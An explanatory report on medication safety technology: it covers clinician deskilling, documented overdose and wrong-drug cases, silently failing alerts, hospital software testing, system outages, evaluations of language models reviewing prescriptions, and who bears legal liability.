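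The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that doctors in four Polish centers performed without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterward. The drop is worrying, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of it.

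It's also uncertain how well this applies to drug treatment. Spotting a growth on a moving image probably depends on constant practice. Doctors have always looked up many drug interactions, and forgetting them may do little harm if a good reference is at hand. Losing the ability to notice that a dose looks wrong would be more serious. Nurses who let a calculator set every heparin or insulin rate get less practice at the arithmetic that would help them notice.

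Software might preserve clinicians' skills better if it left the final step to them. Lester and colleagues describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, also outside medication, that compared three ways of giving people AI help. All three improved people's decisions, but people learned from the task only when they received the AI's explanation without its recommendation and had to reach their own conclusion. A drug program could likewise show a doctor that a patient's kidney function is falling and how the body clears the drug, then let the doctor propose a dose before displaying one.

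Hospitals could measure skill loss directly by adapting the Australian experiment. Each year, the same doctors would prescribe for a few simulated patients with the alerts switched off. If they missed more errors from year to year, that would be an early sign that they were losing the ability to catch them.

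## Documented failures: an overdose, alerts that stopped working and system outages

In 2013, a 16-year-old patient at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one, although a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse had all handled the order and software had checked it several times. Robert Wachter, then chief of the medical service at UCSF Medical Center, interviewed the staff involved for his book *The Digital Doctor*, so there is an unusually full record of what each of them saw.

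### How one tablet became 38½

The patient had a rare genetic disease and took one tablet of Septra, a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, twice a day at home. He was in the hospital for a colonoscopy.

According to Wachter's book, hospital rules required doctors to order doses by weight for children under 40 kilograms. The patient weighed 38.6 kilograms, so the usual dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram came to 193 milligrams. The pharmacist asked the doctor to change the order to 160 milligrams, the amount of trimethoprim in one tablet.

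Salber (2015), in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains that the dose field kept the unit from the original order, which was milligrams per kilogram. The doctor typed 160, meaning milligrams, and the software multiplied it by the patient's weight:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets

The software rounded this to 38½. Because each tablet also contained 160 milligrams, the number of tablets was simply the patient's weight in kilograms.

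The doctor saw the number the pharmacist had asked for but overlooked the unit beside it, then closed an overdose warning. Wachter writes in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that UCSF's doctors received 30,000 alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. The doctor had also just settled the dose with the pharmacist, so the warning would have looked like another false alarm.

The corrected order went back to the pharmacist showing 160, the number the pharmacist had asked for. The pharmacist closed an overdose warning too. UCSF's pharmacists were getting 160,000 alerts a month, or about 220 an hour, day and night. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says the pharmacist shared a room the size of a camper van with three colleagues. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015)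 reports Wachter's view that the staff saw what they expected to see.

A $7 million robot then packed the tablets into sealed, barcoded packages. The pharmacist told Wachter that the hospital had stopped having pharmacists check the robot's work because it was so accurate, according to a passage quoted on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type. The robot counted accurately but could not judge whether the dose made sense.

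The nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward and had been at the hospital for ten months. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office*, the nurse thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. The nurse scanned the first tablet instead, and the scanner showed that the patient was due the rest as well.

The nurse had good reasons to trust that result. The order had already passed a doctor and a pharmacist, and the nurse told Wachter that the system kept signalling that it was right. But the scanner only compared the tablets with the order. Even the patient could explain the dose, because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

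The patient took all the pills. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that staff discovered the mistake after he complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over. He later had a seizure and stopped breathing. He spent about an extra week in intensive care and recovered.

The robot's count and the scanner's approval were both based on the faulty order, so neither was an independent check on it. The patient's usual dose at home was one tablet twice a day. If the software had shown that dose beside the new order, the doctor, pharmacist and nurse could each have seen the mistake without working out the units.

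### Would a person have noticed the pile of tablets?

Wachter thinks a pharmacy technician pouring 39 tablets from a jar would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist. Skeptical Scalpel (2015) argues similarly in *The downsides of automating health care* and adds that most nurses twenty years earlier would have balked at the dose.

This is plausible, but people do not reliably notice excessive doses, even when they handle the drugs themselves. The San Francisco nurse unwrapped every tablet by hand. AHRQ PSNet describes another hospital where a doctor correctly ordered 800 milligrams of phenytoin, a drug for seizures, and a nurse misread it as 8,000. Neither a robot nor a faulty order had led the nurse to accept that dose. The nurse took 32 vials from three dispensing machines and needed two bags of fluid to give the drug. The patient died within minutes of the infusion.

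In its commentary on the case, AHRQ PSNet suggests that the cabinet should have limited withdrawals to four vials and prompted the nurse to check the order before taking more. The limit would have to cover all the cabinets together, or a nurse could still collect 12 vials from three of them.

Tenfold dosing errors still happen. Gupta (2026) describes a two-year-old who died in 2024 after a hospital missed a decimal point in a dose of potassium phosphate.

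The hospital in San Francisco, UCSF, investigated the overdose and found many causes. According to Skeptical Scalpel, they included an overly complex ordering program, a busy satellite pharmacy, alert fatigue and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. The hospital has since changed its software and procedures. Wachter wants staff to be able to stop the process whenever something seems wrong, without being punished if they are mistaken.

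In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care*, Wachter still says that patients are far safer with computers than without them. The overdose neither supports nor refutes this, because one case doesn't show how many wrong orders the software stopped.

### The wrong drug in Nashville

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, made a fatal mistake after bypassing the software. A doctor had ordered the sedative midazolam for a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. Vaught searched a dispensing cabinet for it by typing "VE", the first letters of the brand name Versed. The cabinet listed the drug as midazolam, so the search did not find it.

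Vaught switched the cabinet to override, which gave her access to drugs that nobody had ordered for the patient. She typed the same two letters and chose vecuronium, which paralyzes muscles, including those needed for breathing. A pharmacist had approved the midazolam order about ten minutes earlier, so she could have taken the right drug without an override.

Vaught had other chances to notice that she had the wrong drug. Midazolam is a liquid, while vecuronium is a powder that she had to mix with fluid, and the vial's cap warned of a paralyzing agent. The area where she gave the injection had no barcode scanner. She then left the patient unmonitored. Staff found the patient unresponsive about half an hour later, and the patient died the next day.

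Vaught admitted the error at once, and Vanderbilt fired her in January 2018. The hospital was required to report the mistake to regulators but did not, and federal inspectors investigated only after an anonymous complaint later that year. Tennessee's nursing board revoked Vaught's license in 2021.

In March 2022, a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. Recklessness requires knowingly disregarding a serious risk, whereas a person can be criminally negligent by failing to see a risk they should have seen. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital.

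Vaught's supporters blamed the hospital's systems. Vaught told the nursing board that a new record system had caused delays, so nurses there used overrides every day and could not get even a bag of fluid without one. But a Vanderbilt medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the cabinets' technical problems weeks before the death. The American Nurses Association warned that prosecuting nurses for mistakes would discourage them from reporting errors.

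Prosecutors argued that she had ignored one warning after another. The argument is strong because reading the label would have prevented the death, whatever the state of the cabinets. But it does not excuse the hospital. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a nonprofit, recommends that cabinets require at least five letters for a drug search on override. Typing "VERSE" would not have brought up vecuronium. A scanner in the room would probably also have shown a mismatch.

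Wachter told Lean Blog that the patient safety movement had gone too far in blaming systems for everything. He cited a hospital where staff cleaned their hands only half the time, despite gel dispensers every few feet. People there were choosing to ignore a reasonable rule. This reasoning is harder to apply to Vaught, because the two sides disagreed about whether nurses could do their jobs without overrides. Failing to read a label is also usually a lapse of attention, and punishment is less likely to prevent lapses than to prevent deliberate violations.

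UCSF did not fire anyone over the overdose, and the staff agreed to describe their reasoning, which helped other hospitals learn how the order had got through. The patient survived, and UCSF or prosecutors might have been less lenient after a death.

### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

The overdose warnings in San Francisco appeared as they should have, but nobody heeded them. Warnings can also stop appearing without anyone noticing.

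Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, can damage the thyroid. Brigham and Women's Hospital had an alert that reminded doctors to test the thyroid of patients who had taken the drug for at least a year. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, report that the alert stopped working after someone changed the internal code for amiodarone in another system. The alert still looked for the old code, which remained in some patients' records, so it failed gradually.

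The change happened in late 2009. Patient Safety Solutions' *Clinical Decision Support Malfunction* (2016) explains that the study's lead author noticed the fault by chance while demonstrating the software. The consultancy ThinkReliability dates the discovery and repair to February 2013, so the fault lasted more than three years.

The researchers found three other malfunctions at the Brigham. In one, an error in an outside drug classification system made an alert recommend aspirin or a similar drug for patients who already took one. They also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of those who replied, 93% had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw them at least once a year. Officers who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply.

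The later study *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found the same causes recurring at many organizations. They included updated codes, software upgrades and problems moving alerts from one computing environment to another. These arise from routine maintenance, and the people who do it often don't know which alerts depend on the data they are changing.

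Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine faults involving the way a patient receives a drug, such as by mouth or by injection. Clinicians' comments revealed three of them, all alerts that appeared when they shouldn't have. When one alert told a doctor to monitor drug levels, the doctor replied "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

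Missing alerts don't produce such complaints. One organization's software was supposed to suggest treatment for smokers who weren't getting any, but it missed those who used a nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray contained varenicline, which people also take as a tablet to quit smoking. A researcher found the fault after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

In another organization, the duplicate-drug check ignored any pair of drugs that patients took by different routes. This avoided pointless warnings about, for example, an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet. But a doctor could also order an injected anticoagulant for a patient already taking one by mouth without seeing a duplicate warning. The hospital should have made an exception for anticoagulants.

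### Looking for broken alerts

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a method Mayo Clinic developed to search for malfunctions among its roughly 1,500 interruptive alerts. The team ranked the alerts that staff overrode in hospital from January to June 2023 and looked for sudden changes. A panel of more than thirty clinicians, managers and technical staff then discussed the worst ones.

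Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all the overrides. One warned that nobody had verified the drugs a patient took before admission. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action 99% of the time. The panel found that it appeared when doctors opened the verification step before pharmacists had finished their part.

Another alert, about infection precautions, became much more frequent in April 2023, just after Mayo ended universal masking. Its programming had no error, but it was going to bedside nurses who considered the task outside their job. The team recommended showing it only to infection control staff.

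The method is practical for finding alerts that appear too often, because one meeting can cover most of the overrides. It would probably have missed the amiodarone fault, because an alert that has stopped working produces no overrides and so falls to the bottom of the ranking. The researchers also left out drug interaction and allergy alerts.

A hospital can look for silent failures by counting how often each alert appears and checking for unexpected drops. This works well only for common alerts. If an alert normally appears 20 times a day, a day without any almost certainly indicates a fault. But if an alert appears once a month on average, at random times, the chance of seeing none for three months is e⁻³, or about 5%, even when it is working. A hospital monitoring 100 such alerts would expect about five not to appear in any three-month period, even if all were working.

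Alerts about rare, lethal drug combinations are therefore the hardest to monitor by counting how often they appear. Hospitals can test these alerts more directly by ordering the combination for a fictitious patient, especially after every software update, and checking whether the warning appears.

### Testing hospitals with dangerous orders

The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that publishes hospital safety ratings, runs a national test of this kind. A hospital enters invented patients, with their ages, diagnoses and laboratory results, into its record system. A clinician then orders drugs for them and records how the software responds. Most of the dangerous orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The test also includes some harmless orders to catch hospitals that report alerts for everything. The hospital has at most six hours to finish.

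*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812, so the two averages come from different groups of hospitals. The hospitals that joined later may have been less committed to safety than the first volunteers. If so, the software improved more than the rise in the average suggests.

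*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent scores average about 75%. Almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. Leapfrog has dropped the allergy orders, which nearly every hospital caught, so the newer scores are not directly comparable with the older ones.

Co and colleagues also ran the test on Medi-Span, a commercial drug database, with every alert switched on. They compared the result with the scores of hospitals that used the same database in 2018.

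| Type of dangerous order | Caught with every alert on | Caught by the average hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 100% | 96.6% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Interaction with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Drug unsafe with a diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
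| All types tested | 94% | 65.7% |

The average hospital caught 81.2% of the orders that could have killed a patient, so it missed nearly one in five.

Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Medi-Span, and their conclusion that hospitals' own settings matter most suits the company. But other results support it. Scores ranged from 24.2% to 100% among hospitals that shared the database, and the brand of electronic record explained almost none of the variation. Classen and colleagues also found at least one perfect score with each leading brand. Hospitals did much better than the database alone on orders to give a drug by the wrong route, perhaps because their ordering screens offered only suitable routes.

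If a hospital switches on every alert to raise its score, doctors could miss the new warnings among the false alarms. The test includes few harmless orders, so it is a poor measure of how many false alarms doctors see in a normal day. Hospitals catch only a minority of the orders that are dangerous because of a patient's diagnosis or age. For these, it would be better to add a few alerts about the most harmful combinations and test them silently before doctors see them.

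The test also gives credit for any warning, whether or not a clinician would heed it. UCSF's software would have received credit for the Septra order, because it warned both the doctor and the pharmacist.

Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study that linked every 5-point increase in a hospital's score to 4 fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. If the software alone caused that difference, the rise in average scores from 2009 to 2018 would have prevented about 9 injuries per 100 admissions. The Boston study from the 1990s found fewer than 2 preventable injuries per 100 admissions in total. Studies count injuries differently, but the gap is so large that hospitals with high scores were probably safer for other reasons too.

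### When the whole system goes down

A cyberattack or technical failure can disable nearly all of a hospital's medication software at once. Doctors then write orders on paper, and nobody sees automatic warnings about allergies or drug interactions. Pharmacists check orders by hand, often without the patient's full record. Nurses record doses on printed charts and compare the drug, the wristband and the order by eye.

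Some equipment keeps working during an outage. Smart pumps store their drug libraries in their own memory, so they can still reject an extreme dose. Dispensing cabinets can still open, but they no longer receive approved orders, so hospitals may have to let nurses remove drugs on override, which makes it easier to repeat the kind of mistake Vaught made.

In 2018, Ethan Larsen and colleagues published a study of 80,381 safety reports from a large American health system, 76 of which explicitly involved an outage of the electronic record. Almost half of the 76 concerned laboratory tests, and 14.5% concerned ordering or giving drugs. The laboratory problems matter for medication too, since a doctor cannot safely adjust heparin or potassium without recent results. In 46% of the 76 reports, staff either had no outage procedure or did not follow it.

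A much longer outage began on May 8, 2024, when a ransomware attack hit Ascension, a Catholic health system with about 140 hospitals. Ascension lost access to its electronic records and to some of the systems it used to order drugs and tests. It asked patients to bring their medication bottles, or a list of their medications, to appointments. It did not restore access to the records everywhere until mid-June.

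Doctors and nurses described several medication errors and near misses to KFF Health News and Michigan Public. A nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit in Wichita, Kansas, nearly gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paper record was confusing. Another Wichita nurse, who could not scan the medication, almost gave a critically ill patient the wrong drug. A Detroit emergency physician said a patient needed a ventilator after receiving a narcotic meant for someone else.

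These accounts show how the errors happened, but not how much more common they became. The Pennsylvania reports show that nurses also make such mistakes when the software works. Still, two of the three cases involved the kind of mix-up that scanning is meant to prevent.

In May 2025, another cyberattack forced Kettering Health, which runs 14 medical centers in Ohio, to work on paper for almost two weeks. Kettering canceled elective procedures, which reduced the number of new drug orders that staff had to handle by hand.

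There is no public comparison of medication error rates before and during either outage. Making one would be difficult because hospitals normally collect error reports electronically and staff have less time to file them in a crisis, so reported errors could fall while real ones increased. A hospital could get a better estimate during a planned outage by having observers watch staff give a sample of doses, as researchers did when they first tested barcode scanning.

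Staff may also be out of practice. Handwritten orders had almost disappeared from American hospitals by 2016, so many younger doctors and nurses have never worked with them. A drill needs to include difficult tasks, such as calculating a child's dose or finding out what a patient is allergic to when the record is unavailable.

The risk continues after the software is working again, because staff have to copy the paper records into it. If a nurse gave an anticoagulant at noon and nobody has entered the dose, the screen will show the dose as overdue, and a scan will confirm that the drug matches the order. Until the records are complete, the next nurse has to check the paper chart before giving the drug.

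## Language models that review drug treatment

A language model can use the free text in a patient's record, which most prescribing software ignores. At a San Francisco hospital, a note that the patient took one Septra tablet twice a day at home could have given a model reason to question an order for 38½ tablets. So far, researchers have mostly tested such models on exam questions, invented patients and old prescriptions.

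### From the record to a list of suspected problems

The hospital's software gives the model the patient's drug list and instructions on what to look for, usually along with notes and laboratory results. The model returns a list of suspected problems, each with a reason and a proposed change.

*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built in Singapore. The system prompted a language model with a series of questions about each drug, such as whether the patient had a condition that the drug treats. Finally, it combined the answers into a note with an assessment and a plan.

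The Singapore researchers also tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches reference documents (here, drug monographs and hospital protocols) and adds relevant passages to the model's instructions. Retrieval improved the results of four of the five models, but not those of the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found 51% of the errors without retrieval and 49% with it.

A search by meaning can return a passage about the wrong drug. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, avoided this by looking up each drug's code and giving the model the text of its package insert. If a code had no match, the software flagged the drug for the pharmacist to check by hand. The model's output contained a false statement, such as an invented interaction, for 19.7% of prescriptions without the inserts and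 4.7% with them.

Other designs retrieve the records of past patients instead of reference texts. Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support*, propose finding similar patients, showing the model what doctors prescribed for them, and having it rank possible treatments. A doctor could trace each suggestion to a real case. But if a hospital's doctors habitually prescribe too high a dose, the model will probably suggest that dose too.

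Fixed rules and language models have opposite weaknesses. Suppose a doctor prescribes candesartan with spironolactone and writes that the patient needs both for heart failure and that the laboratory will check potassium daily. A fixed rule that looks only for the combination will warn anyway. A language model can take the note into account and omit the warning. If nobody then orders the potassium tests, the warning would have been more useful.

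A rule also produces the same result every time it is run on the same data, but a language model may not. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, ran a model ten times on each patient's record. Patients it flagged at first were flagged again 96.4% of the time, but those it did not flag at first stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time.

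Hospitals can reduce this variation by making the model always choose the most probable next word, as Liu and colleagues did. Otherwise, the model is harder to test than a fixed rule, which needs only one fictitious order to show that it still works after an update. If a language model misses a dangerous drug combination on 10% of runs, a single test will reveal the fault only one time in ten, and the hospital needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it.

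### Tests against pharmacists

The models look best on exam questions. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) gave 100 questions from Chinese training textbooks to 27 hospital pharmacists and to models released between late 2024 and mid-2025. The models worked alone. On questions with one right answer, the three ranks of pharmacist averaged between 83% and 90%, and the best model, Grok 4, scored 94%.

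Other questions required a short written review of a prescription, which is closer to a pharmacist's work. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.32 for the highest-ranking pharmacists and 0.25 for the lowest-ranking. Even the best model did poorly on this score, which penalized false alarms as well as missed errors.

The pharmacists took the test without reference books, which they would normally use for an unfamiliar dose. The models' training data may also have included some of the textbooks. The results are good evidence that these models could recall a great deal of pharmacology, but weaker evidence that they could review a ward's drug charts.

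Three other studies tested models on patients or prescriptions. The first concerns primary care, where patients see a family doctor, and not hospitals.

| Setting | Reviewer | Problems found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS primary care, 277 real patients | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) alone | 206 of 206 patients with a problem | 12 of 71 patients without one |
| Singapore, 91 errors in invented cases | Pharmacist alone | 46% | 48% of problems reported |
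| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) alone | 51% | 65% of problems reported |
| | Pharmacist with the model | 61% | 43% of problems reported |
| Chinese teaching hospital, 213 real outpatient prescriptions | Pharmacist alone | 34 of 62 faulty prescriptions | 9 of 151 sound ones |
| | Qwen3-14B (April 2025) alone | 62 of 62 | 15 of 151 |
| | Pharmacist with the model | 61 of 62 | 5 of 151 |

In Singapore, the six pharmacists found more errors with the model, but the difference could be due to chance. The gain was clearest for errors that could seriously harm a patient. They found 66% of these with the model and about 44% without it. But they found fewer dosing errors with the model, 43% compared with 52% without it. Ong and colleagues note that Claude's training data was not limited to current dosing guidelines, and they compare the drop to research in which radiologists performed worse when an AI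 gave them wrong predictions.

The Chinese results are much stronger, but they cover a narrower task. Of the 67 errors in the faulty prescriptions, 51 were drugs that did not suit the recorded diagnosis, 11 were wrong doses and 5 were duplicates. The sample had no significant drug interactions. The software also had no information on patients' allergies, kidney function or earlier prescriptions.

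Both pharmacists in that study had only one or two years' experience, so senior staff might gain less. The pharmacists improved the result by dismissing 10 of the model's 15 false alarms, but they also dismissed one real problem. Because the model flagged every faulty prescription by itself, the study can't show how well a pharmacist would catch an error that the model missed. The medical students in Australia did worst in that situation.

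Reviews took an average of 1.12 minutes with the model, down from 2.33. This is a real saving only if the pharmacists still read the prescriptions that carry no warning. Liu and colleagues caution that busy pharmacists may skip these, and recommend auditing them regularly.

### Finding a problem and solving it

Normand and colleagues' study shows that a model with a high detection rate can still make many mistakes. The model flagged all 206 patients with a problem, but it identified every problem and proposed the right change for only 71 of them. It also correctly left 59 patients alone, so it was fully right for 130 of 277 patients, or 46.9%.

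Even the perfect detection rate is probably too high, because one clinician judged every case with the model's answer already on the screen. Normand and colleagues estimate that this raised the clinician's agreement with the model.

Only 25 of the 178 classified failures were factual errors. In one, the model's output wrongly listed the blood thinner clopidogrel as an ingredient in a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a heart drug. Most of the others were errors in applying correct information. The model recommended restarting all four kinds of heart drug that a frail 80-year-old had come off nine months earlier. It flagged ramipril tablets of 2.5 and 1.25 milligrams as an accidental duplicate, although the patient needed both to make up a dose of 3.75 milligrams. It also recommended stopping amitriptyline at once for a patient who needed to come off it gradually.

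The records contained only coded data, so the model could not use doctors' notes, which might have explained why the frail patient's drugs had stopped. But the clinician recognized the model's mistakes from the same coded data, so the missing notes cannot fully explain them.

The clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would cause no harm or only mild harm if someone followed the advice. One failure, a recommendation to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately, could have caused severe harm. The model also did worse with patients on more drugs, with an average score of 0.83 out of 1 for those on up to four and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. This is a concern for hospitals, where long drug lists are common.

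Drug Topics' *Large Language Models Support Antimicrobial Stewardship Pharmacy Services* (2026) describes a study in which DeepSeek, DouBao and Qwen did better at reviewing real inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions than on exams about guidelines. They were particularly good at spotting antibiotics prescribed without a suitable diagnosis, which was also the most common type of error in the Chinese outpatient sample. Matching a drug with a diagnosis takes less judgment than deciding whether a frail patient should restart four drugs.

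Much stronger models have come out since these studies, so the scores are a poor guide to what a hospital could use now. The model *SafeMed-R1* (2026) and doctors in their first two years of training each answered 30 written medication cases. Experts who did not know which answers came from the model rated both sets of answers about equally correct, but rated the model's higher for medication safety.

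However, tools that clinicians use now still make dangerous mistakes. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that researchers found errors in OpenEvidence's answers about medications, including a dangerously high dose. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, describes similar findings by Doximity about general-purpose models. Doximity is promoting its own dose-checking tool, so it has an interest in that result. A few alarming examples also do not show how often a tool is wrong.

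### Hospital deployments

In the summer of 2026, the National University Health System (NUHS) in Singapore announced a set of AI tools for its pharmacies. One of them, MedVerify, checks orders for wrong doses, interactions and contraindications, and flags some for a pharmacist, who decides what to do. NUHS (2026) does not specify whether MedVerify uses a language model. A fixed rule could also produce the warning it gives as an example, about metoclopramide with olanzapine.

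MedVerify was about 95% accurate in early testing. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many orders had problems. If 5% did, software that never flagged anything would also be 95% accurate. At about 6,600 orders a day, a 5% error rate would mean around 330 wrong results, and the risk depends on how many of those are dangerous orders that the software failed to flag.

NUHS plans to introduce the tools from the end of 2027 and hopes to save up to 850 pharmacist hours a week, the same number it says pharmacists now spend on these tasks. Savings close to that would require pharmacists to stop examining many orders themselves, so the hospitals will need to measure what the software misses before they reduce those checks.

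Hospitals already use language models daily for other work. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) reports that a European university hospital built one into its Epic record system, where 1,028 people used it over five months, mainly to find information and write documents. These uses can still affect treatment, because a doctor who relies on a summary that leaves out an allergy may prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to, even without asking the model about the prescription.

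### Who approves the decision

Hospitals can give a language model three levels of authority over drug treatment.

| Arrangement | What a person still does | Evidence for language models |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags a problem and a pharmacist decides | Judges each warning and should still check the other orders | Real hospital prescriptions, reviewed afterward, and invented cases |
| The model drafts an order and a doctor signs | Checks the whole draft, including what it leaves out | Invented cases |
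| The model acts within set limits | Sets the limits and handles exceptions | Pilots of AI-assisted order approval |

Only the first arrangement has evidence from real hospital prescriptions, and those reviews did not affect anyone's treatment. None of these studies measured whether hospital patients were harmed less.

A language model is harder to supervise when it drafts a complete drug plan than when it flags a problem with one drug. A pharmacist who gets a warning can look up the drug, but a doctor who gets a plan has to check every dose and think of drugs that are missing. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 wrote drug plans for eight invented intensive care patients. Critical care clinicians found life-threatening recommendations in 16% to 57% of the plans, depending on the model. These models are all at least three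 years old, and current ones would probably do much better, but doctors would then have less reason to read each plan closely.

The third arrangement would extend autoverification, which most US hospitals already use with fixed conditions. The American Pharmacists Association (APhA) says AI-assisted autoverification is in pilot stages. A sensible design would use fixed rules to limit what the model can approve. For example, the rules might let it approve a usual dose of a laxative but never an anticoagulant, whatever the notes contained.

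When nobody checks the orders a model approves, the number of errors it misses matters most, and the existing tests are far too small to measure it. The Chinese model missed none of 62 faulty prescriptions, but with so small a sample, its true miss rate could be nearly 6%. If 1% of 10,000 orders were faulty, up to six of those 100 could go through unnoticed.

### Whether better warnings restore attention

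Supporters of language models argue that doctors ignore alerts because most are irrelevant, and that they would pay attention again if software raised fewer false alarms. The best support comes from a statistical program that looked for unusual orders, not from a language model. The review *Improving Rural Medication Safety with AI* (2026) summarizes a 2019 Israeli study in which the program produced alerts for only 0.4% of orders. Of these alerts, 85% were clinically valid and 43% led to a change in the order, whereas doctors accept only about a fifth of ordinary interaction alerts. The low alert rate does not show how many dangerous orders the program missed.

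Language models will not necessarily produce so few false alarms. In a sample where 29% of the prescriptions were faulty, 81% of the Chinese system's alerts were correct. Liu and colleagues estimate that this share would fall to 35% if 5% of prescriptions were faulty, and it would be about 9% if 1% were.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomized trial in which experts examined 1,000 outputs behind a language model's most serious alerts. They judged 92% of the outputs safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

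Clinicians at least partly followed about three-quarters of these alerts, but good advice did not get most of them to do what the experts thought right. The trial also found no evidence of a difference in prescribing, such as the correct use of antibiotics, although its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. An earlier study in Nairobi clinics was more encouraging. Normand and colleagues report that clinicians there made 13% fewer treatment errors with a safety check based on GPT-4o.

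The opposite worry is that a fluent explanation makes wrong advice harder to reject. Trials with deliberately flawed diagnostic advice suggest that it does, and more limited evidence on medication suggests the same. The Chinese pharmacists accepted 5 of the model's 15 false alarms, even though each warning came with supporting text from the package insert. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 15% to 58%. The same effect could explain why fewer dosing errors were detected in Singapore.

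Ong and colleagues hope that clinicians will be able to question a language model and get an explanation suited to the patient. Such an explanation could help a pharmacist understand an unfamiliar problem, but it is a poor way to check the model's answer because it comes from the same model and may repeat the same mistake.

Staff who trust the software can pay more attention to its alerts and also accept more of its wrong advice. A hospital could measure both effects by hiding the model's output for a random sample of orders and having senior pharmacists judge all the decisions later. The comparison would show how many errors the model helped staff catch, how many false alarms they accepted, and whether they had stopped finding problems in the orders it did not flag.

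## Who answers for the decision: regulators, hospitals and nurses' contracts

Suppose order-entry software calculates a heparin dose from a wrong weight. A doctor signs the order, a pharmacist verifies it, a nurse gives the drug, and the patient bleeds. In the United States, the patient can sue all three, along with the hospital and the company that sold the software. Courts have not settled how to divide liability when the mistake began with the software.

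### What each party answers for

In a malpractice case, the main question is whether a clinician acted as a reasonably careful member of the same profession would have. This standard applies whether the clinician followed the software's advice or rejected it, so following the software is no defense if a careful doctor would have noticed the mistake.

| Party | Usual claim after a wrong dose | What complicates the claim |
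|---|---|---|
| Prescriber | Signed an order that a careful doctor would have questioned | The screen may have hidden the mistake |
| Pharmacist | Verified an order with an obvious error | The pharmacist may have worked from the same faulty record |
| Nurse | Gave a dose that a careful nurse would have questioned | The nurse could withhold the dose but not correct the order |
| Hospital | Answers for its employees, and for how it chose and set up the software | Many doctors are not employees |
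| Vendor | Sold a badly designed product or failed to warn of a fault | Courts disagree about whether software is a product |

In 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described how companies that sold medical-record software put "hold harmless" clauses in their contracts, which left hospitals and clinicians to pay for injuries even when the software was at fault.

Few court rulings deal directly with advice from software. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University reported finding about fifty court decisions on injuries involving software, mostly older kinds of software. Many malpractice claims also end in a settlement, which sets no precedent.

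According to the lawsuit in *Lowe v. Cerner*, a surgeon ordered continuous oxygen monitoring for a patient after surgery, Cerner's software scheduled it for the next morning, and the patient suffered brain damage. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that a jury could decide whether the software's design was defective. A vendor therefore can't assume that a doctor's signature on the order will protect it from liability.

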